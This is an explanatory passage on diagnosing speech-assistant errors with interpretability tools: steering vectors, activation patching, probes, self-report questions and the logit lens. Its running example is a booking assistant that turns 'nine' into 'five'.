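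An intervention can also produce the right word for the wrong reason. Peng and Nuchged added a vector to Qwen2.5-Omni's hidden states that pointed from neutral towards angry speech. The model then labelled 100% of angry recordings correctly, up from 36.6%. At high strengths, however, such vectors also made the model give the target label to some recordings of the opposite class. An assistant altered this way might say "nine" to everyone, so the developer also has to test it on callers who want five. The same applies to steering a full-duplex model towards the user after an interruption.

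Searching through many patches also inflates patching results. A developer who tries all 336 combinations of layer and position on one failed call may find a patch that corrects it by chance. The same concern applies to the patches that recovered words such as "lice" in Whisper and Qwen2-Audio. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory experiments, which look for promising components, from confirmatory ones, which test a stated hypothesis. The developer can use some calls to find a patch but needs new calls to confirm that it works.

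### Asking the assistant what it heard

Patching every combination for 50 pairs of recordings would take 16,800 runs of the model. Asking the assistant "What time did I ask for?" takes one extra turn per call and also works on commercial models whose hidden states are inaccessible. The developer should ask this immediately after the request, in a copy of the conversation that stops before the assistant's reply. Otherwise the assistant may repeat "five" only because it has just said "five" in that reply.

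If the assistant repeats all twelve hours correctly across many recordings but still books the wrong ones, there is little reason to start by repairing its speech recognition. Another easy test is to give it the same request in writing, if the model accepts text. If it also turns a written "nine" into "five", better audio training is unlikely to fix the problem.

Peng and Nuchged combine such tests into a scale. They measure how often a model gives the right label from three inputs: a transcript that omits the tone, the recording, and a transcript that states the tone. For the assistant, these could be a transcript with the hour blanked out, the recording, and the full transcript. If it confirmed the right hour in 10%, 50% and 90% of cases respectively, the recording would have provided half the improvement that the full transcript did. A low share doesn't prove that the model processes audio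 poorly, because a model that relies on text more than sound would produce the same result.

A model's answer to a direct question can differ from the decoded reading because the question gives the model a new task. It may return to the audio and pick up an hour it had not used for the booking. The two can also differ because a probe learns from labelled examples that the model never had. A probe that Glazer and colleagues trained on 2,000 recordings identified the speaker's gender from Whisper's encoder with 94.6% accuracy. Qwen2-Audio, which uses the same encoder, was right only 87.8% of the time when asked.

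The model may also be biased towards one answer. DeSTA2.5-Audio labelled every recording in one test a statement, even though a linear probe separated questions from statements perfectly. Its internal score for "question" might have been higher for real questions than for statements, but never higher than its score for "statement". If so, correcting the bias would be a better repair than training the model to detect intonation.

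If the caller says "nine" and the assistant reliably repeats it, but the logit lens shows "five" at that word, the developer should suspect the lens first, because a model that had lost the hour could not repeat all twelve hours correctly. If the lens shows "nine" but the assistant says "five", the developer can swap other hours into the recording. If the reading changes with each new hour, the information reached that layer, and patching can then test whether the reply depends on it.
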